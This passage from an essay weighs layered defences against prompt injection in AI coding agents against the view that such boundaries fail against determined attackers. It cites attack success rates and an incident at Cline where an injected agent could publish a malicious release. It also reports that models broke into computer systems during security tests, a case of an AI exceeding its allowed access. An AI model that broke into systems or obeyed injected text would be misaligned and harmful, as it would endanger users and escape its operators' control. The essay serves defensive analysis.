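Some evidence supports relying on several imperfect layers of defence. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents* found that newer agents and models were harder to attack, partly because of better training and partly because of changes to the agents. For example, Cursor and Claude Code now show the model only the names of tools at first, so a hostile description has less opportunity to influence it. Roshan and Nagesh also found that attackers needed more effort and more messages to get past the security guidelines.

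OpenAI reports an even larger effect on a different problem. According to Muller, the company's own measurements showed that its models were more than 100 times less likely to break into computer systems during security tests when they ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt. These tests measured what the models did without an attacker, so they don't show how well the same layers resist prompt injection.

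Layered defences can reduce harm without being perfect. Many attackers will move on if their first attempts fail, and each failed attempt gives the defender a chance to notice them. A company with thousands of agents would reasonably prefer an attack success rate of 0.5% to one of 8.5%.

Critics reply that a security boundary has to hold against the strongest attacker. Nasr and colleagues point out that computer security normally assumes an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of resources. A model's decision about whether to trust some text doesn't meet that standard, and adding another model doesn't change this if an attacker can search for text that fools both. David C of the NCSC similarly advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed.

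The critics are right that an agent reading strangers' text shouldn't have permission to publish releases. If one successful attack could send a malicious release to every user, as at Cline, a success rate of 0.5% per attempt is too high, and a developer can't know that the rate will stay that low. If the worst result is a wrong label on a bug report, rules and filters may be enough, because a maintainer can correct the label.
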